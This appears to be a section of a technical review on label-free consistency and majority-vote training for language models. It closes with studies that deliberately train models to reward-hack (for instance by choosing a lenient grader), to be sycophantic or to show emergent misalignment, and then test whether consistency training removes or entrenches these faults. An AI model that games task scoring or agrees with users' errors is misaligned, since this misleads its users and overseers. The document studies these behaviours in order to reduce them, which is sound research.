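In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a question several times, a rule gives each attempt a reward, and training makes attempts with higher rewards more probable. If correct answers are available, an attempt earns 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for any other. Test-time reinforcement learning, which Zuo and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses the most common final answer in place of the correct one. Training on one question then has five steps:

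1. The model writes a group of solutions, for example eight.
2. A program extracts the final answers and finds the most common one.
3. Each solution earns a reward r of 1 if it ends in that answer and 0 if it doesn't.
4. The program converts each reward into an advantage, A = (r − mean reward) / (standard deviation of the rewards).
5. An update raises the probability of every token in solutions with a positive advantage and lowers it in the others.

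This way of computing advantages comes from group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the most widely used algorithm for this kind of training. GRPO also limits the size of each update and usually penalises the model for moving far from where it started.

Suppose five of eight solutions end in 12 and the other three end in different numbers. The mean reward is 0.625 and the standard deviation is 0.48, so the advantage is +0.77 for each of the five and −1.29 for each of the three. If all eight agree, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. Unlike F²C, this method doesn't need a strict majority. If the most common answer appears in only two of the eight solutions, each of those two has an advantage of +1.73, so solutions with the most common answer are reinforced more strongly when fewer of them share it.

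The method fails when the most popular answer is wrong, because drawing more samples makes that answer more certain to win the vote, and training then makes it even more common. Votes on a single wording can also do harm in other kinds of training. In *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation*, Gkountouras, Jukić and Titov (2026) used a solution with the consensus answer to guide a teacher copy of the model. Accuracy fell by 3.0 points on the 41 of 1,493 prompts where the majority was confidently wrong.

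The model can also collapse into giving one fixed answer. *Co-rewarding* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) shows a solution from a model trained on majority votes. Asked for the sum of a fraction's numerator and denominator, the model correctly works out 109 + 33 = 142, then writes that the value is therefore 0.

### Two wordings that label each other

To prevent this, Zhang and colleagues propose Co-rewarding-I, which labels each wording of a question with the answers to another wording. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, first rewrites every training question, for instance by changing the story around the numbers. The smaller model then writes eight solutions to each wording. A solution earns 1 if it ends in the most common answer to the other wording. Zhang and colleagues compute the advantages within each group of eight and add the objectives for the two wordings together.

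As in swarm distillation, the model's answers to each wording provide the training target for the other, but here the target is a single answer, the most common one. The rewards differ from those in ordinary voting only when the two wordings have different most common answers. If most solutions to the original question end in 12 and most solutions to the rewritten question end in 15, training pushes answers to the original towards 15 and answers to the rewritten question towards 12. This doesn't favour the correct answer, but it stops training from reinforcing the answer that was already most common for each wording. The method makes collapse less likely but doesn't rule it out, because a model that answers 0 to everything would still earn the full reward.

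Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base on the 7,500 questions of the MATH training set. The next table compares Co-rewarding-I with voting on the original wording alone, voting on the original and rewritten questions together, and training on correct answers. AMC and AIME 2024 are mathematics competitions, and LiveCodeBench and CRUX test programming. IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions about its output, and MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU.

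| Benchmark | Untrained | Voting, original wording | Voting, both wordings | Co-rewarding-I | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 72.4 | 79.8 | 80.2 | 81.2 | 82.6 |
| GSM8K | 27.8 | 89.8 | 93.5 | 93.7 | 87.3 |
| AMC | 20.9 | 49.1 | 49.7 | 51.2 | 54.2 |
| AIME 2024 | 3.8 | 15.8 | 15.6 | 15.1 | 17.2 |
| LiveCodeBench | 23.4 | 30.5 | 31.9 | 30.8 | 30.5 |
| CRUX | 54.8 | 63.4 | 64.9 | 66.0 | 63.3 |
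| IFEval | 50.9 | 51.8 | 54.3 | 55.8 | 52.8 |
| MMLU-Pro | 52.9 | 56.9 | 59.5 | 60.0 | 57.1 |

Co-rewarding-I beats voting on the original wording alone on seven of the eight benchmarks, and its average gain across all eight is 2.1 points. Ordinary voting on both wordings already gains 1.6 points, so most of the benefit comes from training on more wordings. Exchanging the labels adds about half a point, which could easily be noise.

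On GSM8K and all four tests outside mathematics, Co-rewarding-I also scores higher than the model trained on correct answers. This doesn't mean that voted labels are better than correct ones, because that model saw only the original wordings. It also did better on the three harder mathematics tests, where knowing the right answer should matter most.

Most of the gain on GSM8K, from 27.8 to 93.7, does not reflect better mathematical ability. *Self-Harmony* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports 84.8 for the same untrained model, and 45.8 on AMC, compared with 20.9 here. The evaluation setups differed, and in the one with the lower scores the untrained model probably lost many points for the form of its answers. Training on any of these rewards would teach it the expected form, just as practice with the answer options may explain much of F²C's transfer between datasets.

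Shao and colleagues found that spurious rewards almost never improved the Llama models they tried, so gains for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct are less likely to be ones that any reward would produce. On MATH-500, this model rose from 39.2 to 46.8 with voting on the original wording and to 50.2 with Co-rewarding-I, compared with 47.0 when trained on correct answers. However, Co-rewarding-I lowered its IFEval score from 57.3 to 48.9. The other two methods caused similar drops, so the harm seems to come from the mathematics training rather than the labels.

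Co-rewarding-I still collapsed on a second training set, DAPO-14k, which has about 14,100 mathematics problems. Zhang and colleagues suspect that these problems are harder to reword in varied ways. Co-rewarding-II, a second version of their method, stayed stable on the same set. It uses only the original wording and takes its votes from a slowly changing copy of the model. After each step, the copy's new weights are a weighted average of its old weights, which count for at least 99%, and those of the model in training.

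This is relevant to the open question of whether F²C takes its votes once or repeats them. After training on DAPO-14k, Qwen3-8B-Base scored 88.4 on GSM8K when the votes came from a copy that never changed, 91.7 when they came from the current model, and 94.0 when they came from the slowly changing copy. Votes that improve slowly may combine the stability of fixed labels with some of the benefit of repeated ones. F²C could also use a slowly changing copy with little extra overhead.

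### Choosing the answer that both wordings support

Self-Harmony, Wang and colleagues' method, also uses two wordings but chooses one answer for both. The model first solves the original question, usually 16 times. It then makes another 16 attempts, each time rewriting the question and solving its own version, so no larger model is needed for the rewriting. The instructions suggest ways to rewrite the question, such as turning it into a story, working backwards from the result or adding irrelevant details.

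Let p₀ be an answer's frequency among the solutions to the original question and p₁ its frequency among the solutions to the rewritten versions. Self-Harmony selects the answer with the highest harmonic mean:

H = 2p₀p₁ / (p₀ + p₁)

In the following example, the remaining solutions are scattered over other answers.

| Answer | Original wording | Rewritten wording | Sum | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
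| Correct | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| Wrong | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.75 | 0.24 |

Adding the frequencies selects the wrong answer, because its popularity under one wording outweighs its rarity under the other. The harmonic mean selects the correct one. Rewriting the formula shows why:

H = ½ × [(p₀ + p₁) − (p₀ − p₁)² / (p₀ + p₁)]

The first term is the sum of the frequencies, and the second penalizes the difference between them. For the wrong answer, the penalty is 0.45² / 0.75 = 0.27, which gives a score of (0.75 − 0.27)/2 = 0.24. An answer that never appears under one of the wordings scores zero. In this example, Co-rewarding-I would train the model towards the correct answer on the original wording and towards the wrong answer on the rewritten one.

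Preferring stable answers makes sense only if correct answers are more stable than wrong ones. Under Wang and colleagues' view-invariance assumption, the correct answer has about the same probability for any two wordings with the same meaning, while the probabilities of wrong answers vary. As support, they report that several models repeated a correct answer after a rewrite of the question much more often than a wrong one. Part of this difference would appear even if correct answers had no special stability, because they are more common on easy questions, where the model usually gives the same answer anyway.

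The assumption can fail in two ways. First, a misconception may be equally common under both wordings. If the wrong answer in the example had a frequency of 0.50 under each, its harmonic mean would be 0.50, beating the correct answer at 0.35. With no difference between the wordings to penalise, the harmonic mean selects the same answer as an ordinary vote. Second, the correct answer may be the one whose frequency varies between wordings. If a rewrite makes the problem harder, the correct answer might drop from 0.60 to 0.15 while a common slip stays at 0.35. The harmonic mean then selects the slip, although adding the frequencies would have selected the correct answer.

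The second failure can occur because some rewrites change the problem. Wang and colleagues gave GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 a sample of GSM8K problems and their rewrites. GPT-4o solved 98.4% of the originals but only 87.3% of the rewrites, and Claude Sonnet 4 solved 99.2% and 87.9%. Wang and colleagues take the models' identical answers on about 89% of the pairs as evidence that the rewrites keep the meaning, but this also means that roughly one rewrite in nine changed a strong model's answer. One rewrite turned a request to minimise an algebraic expression into a story about four children carrying water to their baths, and asked how many minutes they need. The damage is limited because the model writes a new version for each attempt, so one bad rewrite affects only one vote.

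Wang and colleagues also derive the harmonic mean from information theory. Their objective rewards an answer for being frequent overall and applies a penalty, weighted by λ, if it depends on the wording. They argue that λ = 0 gives the ordinary sum, λ = 1 the geometric mean (√(p₀p₁)) and λ = 2 the harmonic mean.

One step in this derivation doesn't hold. It replaces the entropy of an answer's average frequency with the average frequency because the two rise together, but this can change which answer wins once the penalty is subtracted. For instance, one answer might have a frequency of 0.10 under both wordings, while another has 0.25 under one and 0.05 under the other. The harmonic mean ranks the first answer higher (0.10 against 0.08), but the original objective with λ = 2 ranks the second higher (0.34 against 0.33). The harmonic mean is still a reasonable rule, but the evidence for it has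 to come from experiments.

### How well the harmonic mean works

Wang and colleagues trained five models on the unlabelled test questions from each of six benchmarks and compared Self-Harmony with other label-free methods that had the same number of attempts. The table gives averages over MATH-500, GSM8K, AIME 2024, AMC, GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro.

| Model | Untrained | Majority vote | Co-rewarding-I | Self-Harmony | Correct answers |
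|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 29.2 | 44.2 | 44.7 | 48.2 | 61.9 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 33.6 | 54.7 | 51.0 | 57.8 | 83.4 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 48.5 | 62.2 | 53.9 | 62.3 | 85.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 19.9 | 36.7 | 39.5 | 43.0 | 73.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 30.7 | 38.6 | 37.6 | 42.9 | 77.4 |

Self-Harmony came first or tied for first in 28 of the 30 combinations of model and benchmark, and none of its runs collapsed. It beat majority voting by three to six points for four of the five models, but by only 0.1 points for Qwen3-8B-Base, the strongest model before training.

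Co-rewarding-I did worse than majority voting on three of the five models. This comparison is less favorable to the method than its original tests, because Wang and colleagues replaced the 32-billion-parameter rewriter with a model the same size as the one being trained.

Each model trained on the questions it was tested on, so these scores don't show whether it improved on new questions. The column for training with correct answers as rewards is an upper limit that includes memorisation. In that column, Qwen3-8B-Base reached 93% on GPQA Diamond, a very hard benchmark.

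Much of Self-Harmony's gain seems to come from parts of the method other than the harmonic mean. When Wang and colleagues chose labels by majority votes instead and kept the rest of the method, the MATH-500 score fell from 78.5 to 77.3 for the 4B model and from 79.8 to 79.0 for the 8B model. Exchanging labels as in Co-rewarding-I gave 76.5 and 78.4. MATH-500 has 500 questions, so the harmonic mean's 0.8-point gain for the 8B model is four questions.

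The harmonic mean appears to produce better labels. On MATH-500 problems of middle difficulty, 80–85% of its labels were correct, the highest rate of the three methods compared. Wang and colleagues also sorted questions by whether the untrained Qwen3-4B-Base gave the same answer in more than half of its solutions (a confident majority) and whether that answer was correct.

| Untrained model's majority | Labels correct, majority vote (%) | Labels correct, Self-Harmony (%) |
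|---|---|---|
| Confident and correct | 96.1 | 99.2 |
| Confident and wrong | 65.6 | 79.7 |
| Not confident, correct | 90.6 | 95.3 |
| Not confident, wrong | 60.2 | 68.8 |

The second row doesn't show that a second wording can correct an error the model makes consistently, which would have been the most important result in the study. A model with a firm misconception would repeat its wrong answer when sampled again. But in a separate test without any training, an ordinary vote over 32 solutions was right on 75.8% of the questions in that group, so the model can't have had firm misconceptions about most of them. Most of the wrong majorities must have been unstable or depended on how Wang and colleagues sorted the questions.

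### Dropping the invariance assumption

In *TIMBRE*, Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026) extend the harmonic mean to models that answer questions about images. They doubt that the correct answer stays equally probable when the presentation changes, because altering an image can hide the detail the question depends on. Their method combines two versions of the image with two ways of answering, giving four views. The second version has different brightness, contrast and colour saturation, and some added noise. In the second way of answering, the model rewrites the question before solving it.

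Each view v has a weight w(v), and the weights add up to one. The score of an answer with frequency p(v) in each view is the weighted harmonic mean:

H = 1 / Σᵥ (w(v) / p(v))

Lyu and colleagues add a small amount to every count, so an answer that is missing from one view doesn't automatically score zero. They prove that the scores, scaled to add up to one, form the distribution with the smallest weighted distance from the four views, where the distance is the χ² divergence. This makes the rule an exact compromise between the views without any assumption about the correct answer. They also show that

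H = m / (1 + Γ)

where m is the answer's weighted average frequency and Γ measures how much its frequency varies between views. In the earlier two-wording example, the wrong answer has m = 0.375 and Γ = 0.56, which gives 0.24 again. The correct answer wins whenever its rival's variation is large enough to cancel the rival's lead in average frequency.

This analysis gives the exact condition for success, but no reason to expect real questions to meet it. A misconception equally common in all four views has Γ = 0 and keeps its full lead. Lyu and colleagues acknowledge that their method can still reinforce a wrong consensus. Dropping the invariance assumption makes the theory more realistic, but whether the correct answer is usually the stable one still has to be tested empirically.

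The weights adapt during training. If changing the images tends to shift the frequency of the chosen answer, both views with altered images lose weight, and the same applies to rewritten questions. A shift can also mean that the new view corrected a mistake, but the method can't detect when this happens. The effect is mild with the published settings, where a lasting average shift of 0.2 changes the balance between original and altered images only from 50:50 to about 55:45.

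TIMBRE also gives a rewritten attempt a bonus when the two ways of answering produce different answers and the attempt agrees with the chosen one. This encourages rewrites that lead to an independent answer rather than near copies of the question. F²C's alignment losses, by contrast, penalise differences between templates.

Lyu and colleagues trained three sizes of Qwen3-VL with TIMBRE and evaluated them on held-out questions from six benchmarks, mostly mathematics with diagrams. TIMBRE beat TTRV, an earlier method that rewards frequent answers to a single presentation of a question, in 17 of 18 cases, by 1.1 points on average. It beat the untrained model by 2.4 points on average but scored below it in five cases, including all three model sizes on MathVision.

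The choice of averaging rule again matters little. On new questions from MathVista, the 4B model scored 75.5 with the weighted harmonic mean, 75.0 with equal weights and 75.4 with a weighted ordinary average. On DynaMath, the scores were 67.7, 67.5 and 67.6, in the same order.

### Grouping similar answers before the vote

Answers in ordinary language rarely match word for word, even when they mean the same thing. "A red bus", "The bus is red" and "It's a red bus" would count as three different votes. Chou, Chandhok and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Consistency in Vision Language Models*, therefore group similar answers before they count them. Their method works on one question at a time, when someone asks it, and needs several variants of that question:

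1. The model answers every variant.
2. A program puts two answers in the same group if their spelling is at least 85% similar.
3. The most frequent answer in the largest group becomes the pseudo-label.
4. The model takes one to four training steps and then answers again.

The training loss has two parts that closely resemble those of F²C. One is the cross-entropy of the pseudo-label under every variant. The other compares the model's word probabilities, averaged over each answer, between pairs of variants.

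Similar spelling is a poor measure of whether two answers mean the same thing. Chou and colleagues mention token set ratio as an example of their similarity measure. It counts two answers as identical if one contains all the words of the other, so it would group "The valve is open" with "The valve is not open", but it would put "car" and "automobile" in different groups.

They tested the method on reworded questions, images redrawn in artistic styles, and images with an object covered. The table shows accuracy and the percentage of answers that agree across variants, with the number of training steps chosen separately for each question.

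| Model | What varies | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Consistency before | Consistency after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | Wording | 66.7 | 72.1 | 65.8 | 93.6 |
| Qwen2-VL | Image style | 21.1 | 22.6 | 61.7 | 99.1 |
| Qwen2-VL | Covered object | 29.1 | 30.4 | 34.6 | 99.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | Wording | 36.2 | 39.6 | 48.6 | 79.1 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | Image style | 9.6 | 17.9 | 19.0 | 33.9 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | Covered object | 16.1 | 31.0 | 65.6 | 72.1 |

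On restyled images, Qwen2-VL ended up almost perfectly consistent but wrong more than three quarters of the time. The consistency scores are also less impressive than they look, because the model trained on the same variants that the test compares. Returning the pseudo-label for every variant would give 100% consistency with no training. Training is worthwhile only if it makes the answers more accurate than the pseudo-label or improves the model on other questions.

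As in F²C, most of the gain in consistency comes from the vote. In a test on reworded questions with another model, LLaVA-Next, comparing the word probabilities raised consistency only from 52.3% to 52.9%. The pseudo-label loss alone raised it to 85.6%, and both together raised it to 90.2%.

### Rewarding similarity instead of counting votes

Longer answers may not fall into groups that a vote can count. For example, two good explanations of why the sky is blue can make mostly the same points in different sentences. *Improving Consistency in Retrieval Augmented Systems With Group Similarity Rewards* (2025) replaces the vote with a reward for resembling the other answers. Its method, PS-GRPO, trains systems that look up documents and write answers from them.

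Rewording a question changes both which documents such a system finds and how the model uses them. On TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, the documents found for two paraphrases overlapped by only 32.5% on average. According to a judge model, 77.8% of Llama-3.1-8B's answers agreed across paraphrases. Agreement rose to 88.5% when every paraphrase came with the same documents, so wording still affected some of the model's answers.

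PS-GRPO uses six paraphrases of each question and four answers to each paraphrase. Each answer's reward is its average similarity to the answers for the other five paraphrases, so no single answer becomes the target. The usual GRPO step then makes answers that resemble many others more likely.

If similarity meant an exact match, the reward would be a soft vote. An answer that matched 12 of the 20 answers to the other paraphrases would get a reward of 0.6, and one that matched eight would get 0.4. With longer answers, exact matches are so rare that nearly every reward would be zero, so PS-GRPO uses BLEU, which measures how many words or short word sequences two texts share. To save computation, training compares each answer with three others instead of all 20.

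Training for long answers did not use reference answers. The next table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B on ELI5, which asks for explanations in simple terms, and on Natural Questions, which consists of real search queries. A larger model judged correctness and agreement.

| Dataset | Measure (%) | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELI5 | Correct | 74.0 | 78.0 |
| ELI5 | Agreement, documents vary | 62.8 | 72.7 |
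| ELI5 | Agreement, same documents | 74.2 | 80.8 |
| Natural Questions | Correct | 61.0 | 59.0 |
| Natural Questions | Agreement, documents vary | 53.2 | 59.3 |
| Natural Questions | Agreement, same documents | 68.2 | 75.5 |

Agreement rose by six to ten points on both datasets, with little change in correctness. The judge assessed content, so the gain reflects more than similar wording. On ELI5 with the smaller Qwen-2.5-3B, using BLEU on single words and word pairs as the reward led to 42.0% agreement and 58% correct answers, compared with 37.7% and 49% for exact matching. BERTScore, which compares meaning, gave about the same results as BLEU but took much more computation.

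The larger gains reported for short answers came from training that used labels, because it also rewarded correct answers. A test on TriviaQA with Qwen-2.5-3B compared rewarding similarity, correctness, and both. Similarity alone gave 79.0% agreement and 51.5% exactly correct answers, correctness alone gave 75.0% and 54.0%, and the combination gave 81.8% and 60.0%. Each reward seems to improve the results in a way the other does not.

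Word overlap can also reward similar wording over shared meaning. "The dose is 5 mg daily" and "The dose is 50 mg daily" share five of their six words, while "Take 5 mg every day" gives the same advice as the first sentence but shares only two of its five words with it. A model could also raise its reward by giving short, generic answers that resemble each other whatever the question. For long answers, PS-GRPO therefore adds a small penalty for moving away from the original model, which makes a drift toward generic answers less likely but also limits how much the model can improve.

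## What consistency training does to a model that misbehaves

Majority-vote training could strengthen a bad habit that a model shows under most phrasings. Suppose a user writes, "I think the greatest common divisor of 48 and 18 is 8. Is that right?" The correct answer is 6, but a sycophantic model, which agrees with users even when they are wrong, would say yes. The reworded prompts would still state the user's mistaken belief, so the model would probably agree each time, and the vote would make agreement the training target.

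Africa and Mani (2026), of the UK AI Security Institute, tested whether this happens in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*. They trained open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters to misbehave, then applied seven consistency training methods to them. They did not test F²C. They report 602 runs, but their results for each kind of misbehavior add up to 682, apparently because the total leaves out half of the runs for two of the methods.

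### Four deliberate faults

Africa and Mani first fine-tuned each model to have one of four faults. In most runs, the faulty model then answered new prompts, a consistency method turned those answers into training targets, and the model trained on them. Finally, they measured the fault again.

| Fault | Training that causes it | Test | Average rate before consistency training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Examples of gaming a task's scoring | 24 tasks that allow cheating, for instance by choosing a lenient grader | 76.1% |
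| Emergent misalignment | Subtly risky financial advice | 56 open questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world | 18.0% |
| Spurious correlation | Restaurant reviews in which a mention of ambiance goes with a positive rating | Reviews that break this pattern | 40.3% |
| Sycophancy | About 20 problems in which the model confirms a user's correct answer | Similar problems in which the user is wrong | 77.6% |

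In emergent misalignment, a model trained on one narrow kind of harmful answer tends to behave badly on other topics. The sycophancy training teaches the model to confirm whatever the user proposes, but contains no wrong answers.

### Keeping an answer that another format supports

Multi-view consistency is the closest of the seven methods to voting across phrasings. The model answers each prompt in three ways: directly, after step-by-step reasoning, and in JSON. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, judges whether the direct answer means the same as each of the other two. If the direct answer matches at least one, it becomes a training target. Otherwise, the method drops the prompt.

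This amounts to a vote among three answers that only the direct answer can win. If the other two agree with each other but contradict the direct answer, multi-view consistency discards the question, whereas F²C would train the model towards their answer. Multi-view consistency also trains the model only on the direct prompt, while F²C trains it on every template.

A filter like this can increase or reduce the share of faulty targets. Suppose 60% of a model's direct answers are faulty. If another format supports 90% of the faulty answers and 50% of the sound ones, the faulty share of the remaining targets rises to 0.54 / (0.54 + 0.20) = 73%. If it supports 30% of the faulty answers and 80% of the sound ones, the share falls to 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.32) = 36%.

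### Results by fault

The next table gives the percentage of runs in which each fault became less common. The middle column leaves out two methods that train the model towards the answer to a "clean" prompt instead of a majority vote.

| Fault | All seven methods | Without the two clean-prompt methods | Multi-view consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 63% | 53% | 41% |
| Emergent misalignment | 72% | 64% | 76% |
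| Spurious correlation | 50% | 50% | 37% |
| Sycophancy | 25% | 25% | 22% |

The improvement in reward hacking depends heavily on the two clean-prompt methods. Without them, reward hacking fell in 72 of 135 runs, close to the half expected by chance. The sycophancy result is the same with or without them.

Sycophancy fell in only 25% of runs, but it did not necessarily rise in the other 75%, because Africa and Mani count only falls and treat no change the same as a rise. The average starting rate of sycophancy was 77.6%, so some models probably already agreed with almost every wrong answer and could hardly become more sycophantic. Different methods also start from the same faulty models, so the runs are not independent, and the study's very small p-values overstate how certain the result is.

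### Training towards the answer to a clean prompt

*Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* (Chua, Rees et al., 2024) introduced the first of the clean-prompt methods, bias-augmented consistency training (BCT). BCT records the model's answer to an ordinary question, adds a misleading cue to the question, such as a user's suggestion that option B is correct, and trains the model to give the recorded answer anyway.

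Chua and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 on suggestions that pointed to random options. They measured how much more often the model chose a wrong option when the prompt pushed it toward that option. On tasks not used in training, this excess fell from 23% to 3%, compared with 16% for a control trained on its own answers to ordinary prompts. For eight other kinds of bias, it fell from 43% to 27% on average, compared with 38% for the control.

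Activation consistency training (ACT) applies the same idea to a model's internal states. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) run the model on the clean prompt and on the version with the cue, which they call the wrapped prompt. The loss is the squared distance between the two sets of hidden states, averaged over all layers and over the words that both prompts share at the end. The clean states are held fixed, so training moves the wrapped states toward them.

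BCT and ACT use the prompt without the misleading suggestion as the target, rather than taking a vote. They would do this even if 14 of 15 prompts contained the same suggestion, in which case a majority vote could easily follow it.

These two methods had much larger effects than the others in Africa and Mani's experiments, which included 20 runs for each combination of method and fault. Changes are in percentage points.

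| Fault | BCT: runs with a fall | BCT: average change | ACT: runs with a fall | ACT: average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 95% | −48.5 | 100% | −55.2 |
| Emergent misalignment | 95% | −17.5 | 95% | −17.2 |
| Spurious correlation | 70% | −13.2 | 30% | +9.5 |
| Sycophancy | 35% | +10.0 | 10% | +18.8 |

Some of the large falls may have come from damage to the models, since a model that can no longer do a task cannot cheat at it either. Africa and Mani report an average MMLU score of 25.7% after BCT and 28.2% after ACT, compared with 52–53% after the other five methods. Random guessing on MMLU's four options gives 25%. It is hard to know how serious the damage was, because their tables of MMLU scores by method and by model are inconsistent with each other.

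### Do scattered faults lose and coherent ones win?

Africa and Mani suggest that the outcome depends on how similar the model's bad answers are. Reward hacking takes many forms, such as guessing the test cases or repeating a question to inflate a word count. If different attempts cheat in different ways, no single way of cheating dominates. Sycophantic answers nearly all confirm and praise what the user said, so they agree with each other. Khattar, Rashid and colleagues (2026) report a similar pattern in *Amplification Effects in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*. Majority-vote rewards strengthened whichever behaviour was already dominant, with a larger effect when answers were uniform than when they varied.

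As evidence of coherence, Africa and Mani compared the training targets that an 8-billion and a 70-billion-parameter model produced for the same prompts. The KL divergence between the two models' targets was about ten times higher for reward hacking than for sycophancy. But this measures differences between models, not between phrasings, and the sycophancy prompts are all similar arithmetic problems, while the reward-hacking tasks vary widely. A more direct test, which they do not report, would be to count how often a model gives the same faulty answer after the format changes.

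They also prove a proposition about methods that generate several answers and train on the highest-scoring one, where the score might be the model's confidence. Let η(s) be the probability that an answer with score s is faulty. If η never falls as s rises, the chosen answer is at least as likely to be faulty as a random one, and choosing from more candidates never lowers the risk. If η never rises, the opposite holds.

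For example, suppose half of all answers score high and half score low, and 60% of the high-scoring answers and 40% of the low-scoring ones are faulty. A random answer is faulty half the time. The highest-scoring of three answers has a high score unless all three are low, which happens one time in eight, so it is faulty with probability 0.875 × 0.6 + 0.125 × 0.4 = 57.5%. The proposition doesn't directly cover a majority vote, because it assumes that each answer's score is independent of the other answers.

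This mechanism explained little of the observed change. The curves for η were mostly close to flat. In one case, the share of faulty answers varied only between 47% and 56% across the range of scores, which is too little to explain average changes of more than 20 points. Choosing from more candidates also did not consistently help. Africa and Mani tested three methods on reward hacking with different numbers of candidates. Using a single candidate, which leaves nothing to choose from, gave the largest reduction for two of the methods and nearly the largest for the third.

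### What self-training does without any agreement

Africa and Mani ran a control called greedy self-training to separate the effect of agreement from that of further training. In this control, the model answers each prompt once, always choosing the most probable next token, and then trains on that answer. They ran it on four of the five smaller models. The table gives average changes in percentage points for models of up to 20 billion parameters.

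| Fault | Greedy self-training | Multi-view consistency | Average of the five methods without a clean prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | −7.1 | −2.0 | −9.1 |
| Emergent misalignment | −0.8 | −1.4 | −1.8 |
| Spurious correlation | +1.2 | +2.5 | −0.3 |
| Sycophancy | −0.7 | +4.2 | +4.2 |

The control reduced reward hacking almost as much as the five methods did on average, and more than multi-view consistency did, without comparing any answers. This undermines half of the explanation. Training may still remove scattered faults, but it doesn't need a vote to do so, because choosing the most probable token at each step already tends to leave out behaviour that appears only occasionally in random samples.

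Africa and Mani attribute most of the changes to the difference between the training targets and the model's usual output. The source of the targets matters. When they replaced half of the reward-hacking targets with answers from an 8-billion-parameter model that did not reward-hack, the reduction in reward hacking roughly doubled. When the replacements came from a stronger 70-billion-parameter model, the reduction almost disappeared, a result they cannot fully explain.

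For sycophancy, the control supports the other half of the explanation. Like the control, multi-view consistency trains on the most probable answer to the direct prompt. It differs mainly in requiring that another format support that answer. In matched runs, it raised sycophancy by 7.2 points more than the control did, so this requirement seems to have made the fault worse. The evidence is weak, though, because the p-value is 0.042 and this was one of several comparisons.

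### How much depends on one model

Averaged over the five methods without a clean prompt, sycophancy rose by 19.8 points in the base version of Llama-3.1-8B and fell by 0.2 points in the instruction-tuned version. Africa and Mani conclude that training on human feedback protects a model from this increase. They do not report how sycophantic each version was before consistency training, so the instruction-tuned version may have had less room to get worse.

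The base Llama model accounts for nearly all of the average rise in sycophancy. Each of the five smaller models had about the same number of runs, so its 19.8-point rise contributes about 4.0 points of the 4.2-point average. Sycophancy in the other four must have stayed about level on average. The result is therefore less general than the 25% figure suggests, although large effects in base models still matter to developers who use consistency training before instruction tuning. F²C's main tests use instruction-tuned models, and this evidence gives less reason to expect a rise in those.

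Larger models may behave differently. In 70-billion-parameter models, reward hacking rose in all ten runs, by 23.0 points on average, while emergent misalignment fell in all ten of its runs. Africa and Mani suggest that larger models cheat more coherently, which would fit their explanation, but they used only one random seed and did not measure coherence across phrasings at this size.

### Why ordinary models became less sycophantic

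Irpan and colleagues used BCT and ACT on models that had not been deliberately given a fault, and got the opposite result for sycophancy. They tested each model on MMLU questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer, and measured how often it avoided that answer and how accurate it was on the unmodified questions.

| Model | Avoids the suggestion, before | After BCT | After ACT | MMLU, before | After BCT | After ACT |
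|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9 | 61.7 | 64.0 | 61.0 | 61.6 | 58.6 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4 | 80.0 | 82.4 | 76.9 | 78.7 | 77.7 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1 | 74.0 | 73.3 | 65.9 | 66.0 | 66.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8 | 79.5 | 80.1 | 81.4 | 82.3 | 83.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0 | 89.2 | 86.7 | 90.3 | 89.1 | 87.8 |

The four Gemma models improved by 10 to 15 points, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, already the most resistant, improved by up to 3. MMLU accuracy barely changed in most cases, so these methods do not have to damage a model.

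The two studies may disagree because they started with different models. BCT and ACT copy the model's behaviour on the clean prompt, so they help only if that behaviour is good. An ordinary model's answer to a question without a suggestion may be factually wrong, but it does not depend on the user's opinion. Africa and Mani point out that their models were sycophantic throughout, so even their answers to clean prompts were often sycophantic. Irpan and colleagues warn that their methods could make a model consistently unsafe, so in their work on jailbreaks they trained only on harmful requests that the model refused when no jailbreak was added.

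This explanation doesn't fully fit Africa and Mani's example. Their clean prompt asks only for the greatest common divisor of 56 and 21, so it gives the model no opinion to agree with. The models may have learned to write confirmations regardless of the prompt, or BCT and ACT may have damaged their arithmetic so that they could no longer correct a user's mistake.

Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, provide better evidence that the result depends on the clean answers. They too deliberately trained models to misbehave, but the models did so almost only when given a particular system prompt, an instruction placed before the conversation. Without that prompt, they behaved well. BCT trained them to give the same good answers when the prompt was present, and the fault nearly disappeared in all three models. Training a model to misbehave therefore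 does not by itself make BCT backfire.

Training a model on good clean answers can still make it behave worse in other situations. When Gautam and colleagues trained Gemma-3-27B to stay calm after a user repeatedly rejected its work, it almost stopped giving frustrated responses. But the share of jailbreaks that succeeded against it rose from 49% to 87%, perhaps because it had learned to keep cooperating under pressure.

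### Which differences the prompts include

Whether a model repeats a fault consistently depends on what changes between prompts. *Position* (Pres, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes sycophancy as a failure of invariance, because a model's answer should not change with the user's stated belief. A sycophantic model contradicts itself when that belief differs between prompts, but answers consistently when only the format differs. Multi-view consistency changes only the format, so it cannot expose sycophancy.

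F²C's templates have the same limitation. They reword the instruction and the answer options but insert the same question each time, so a mistaken opinion in the question would appear under every template. A large majority would not protect against this error, just as it did not when nearly unanimous votes on WiC were wrong.

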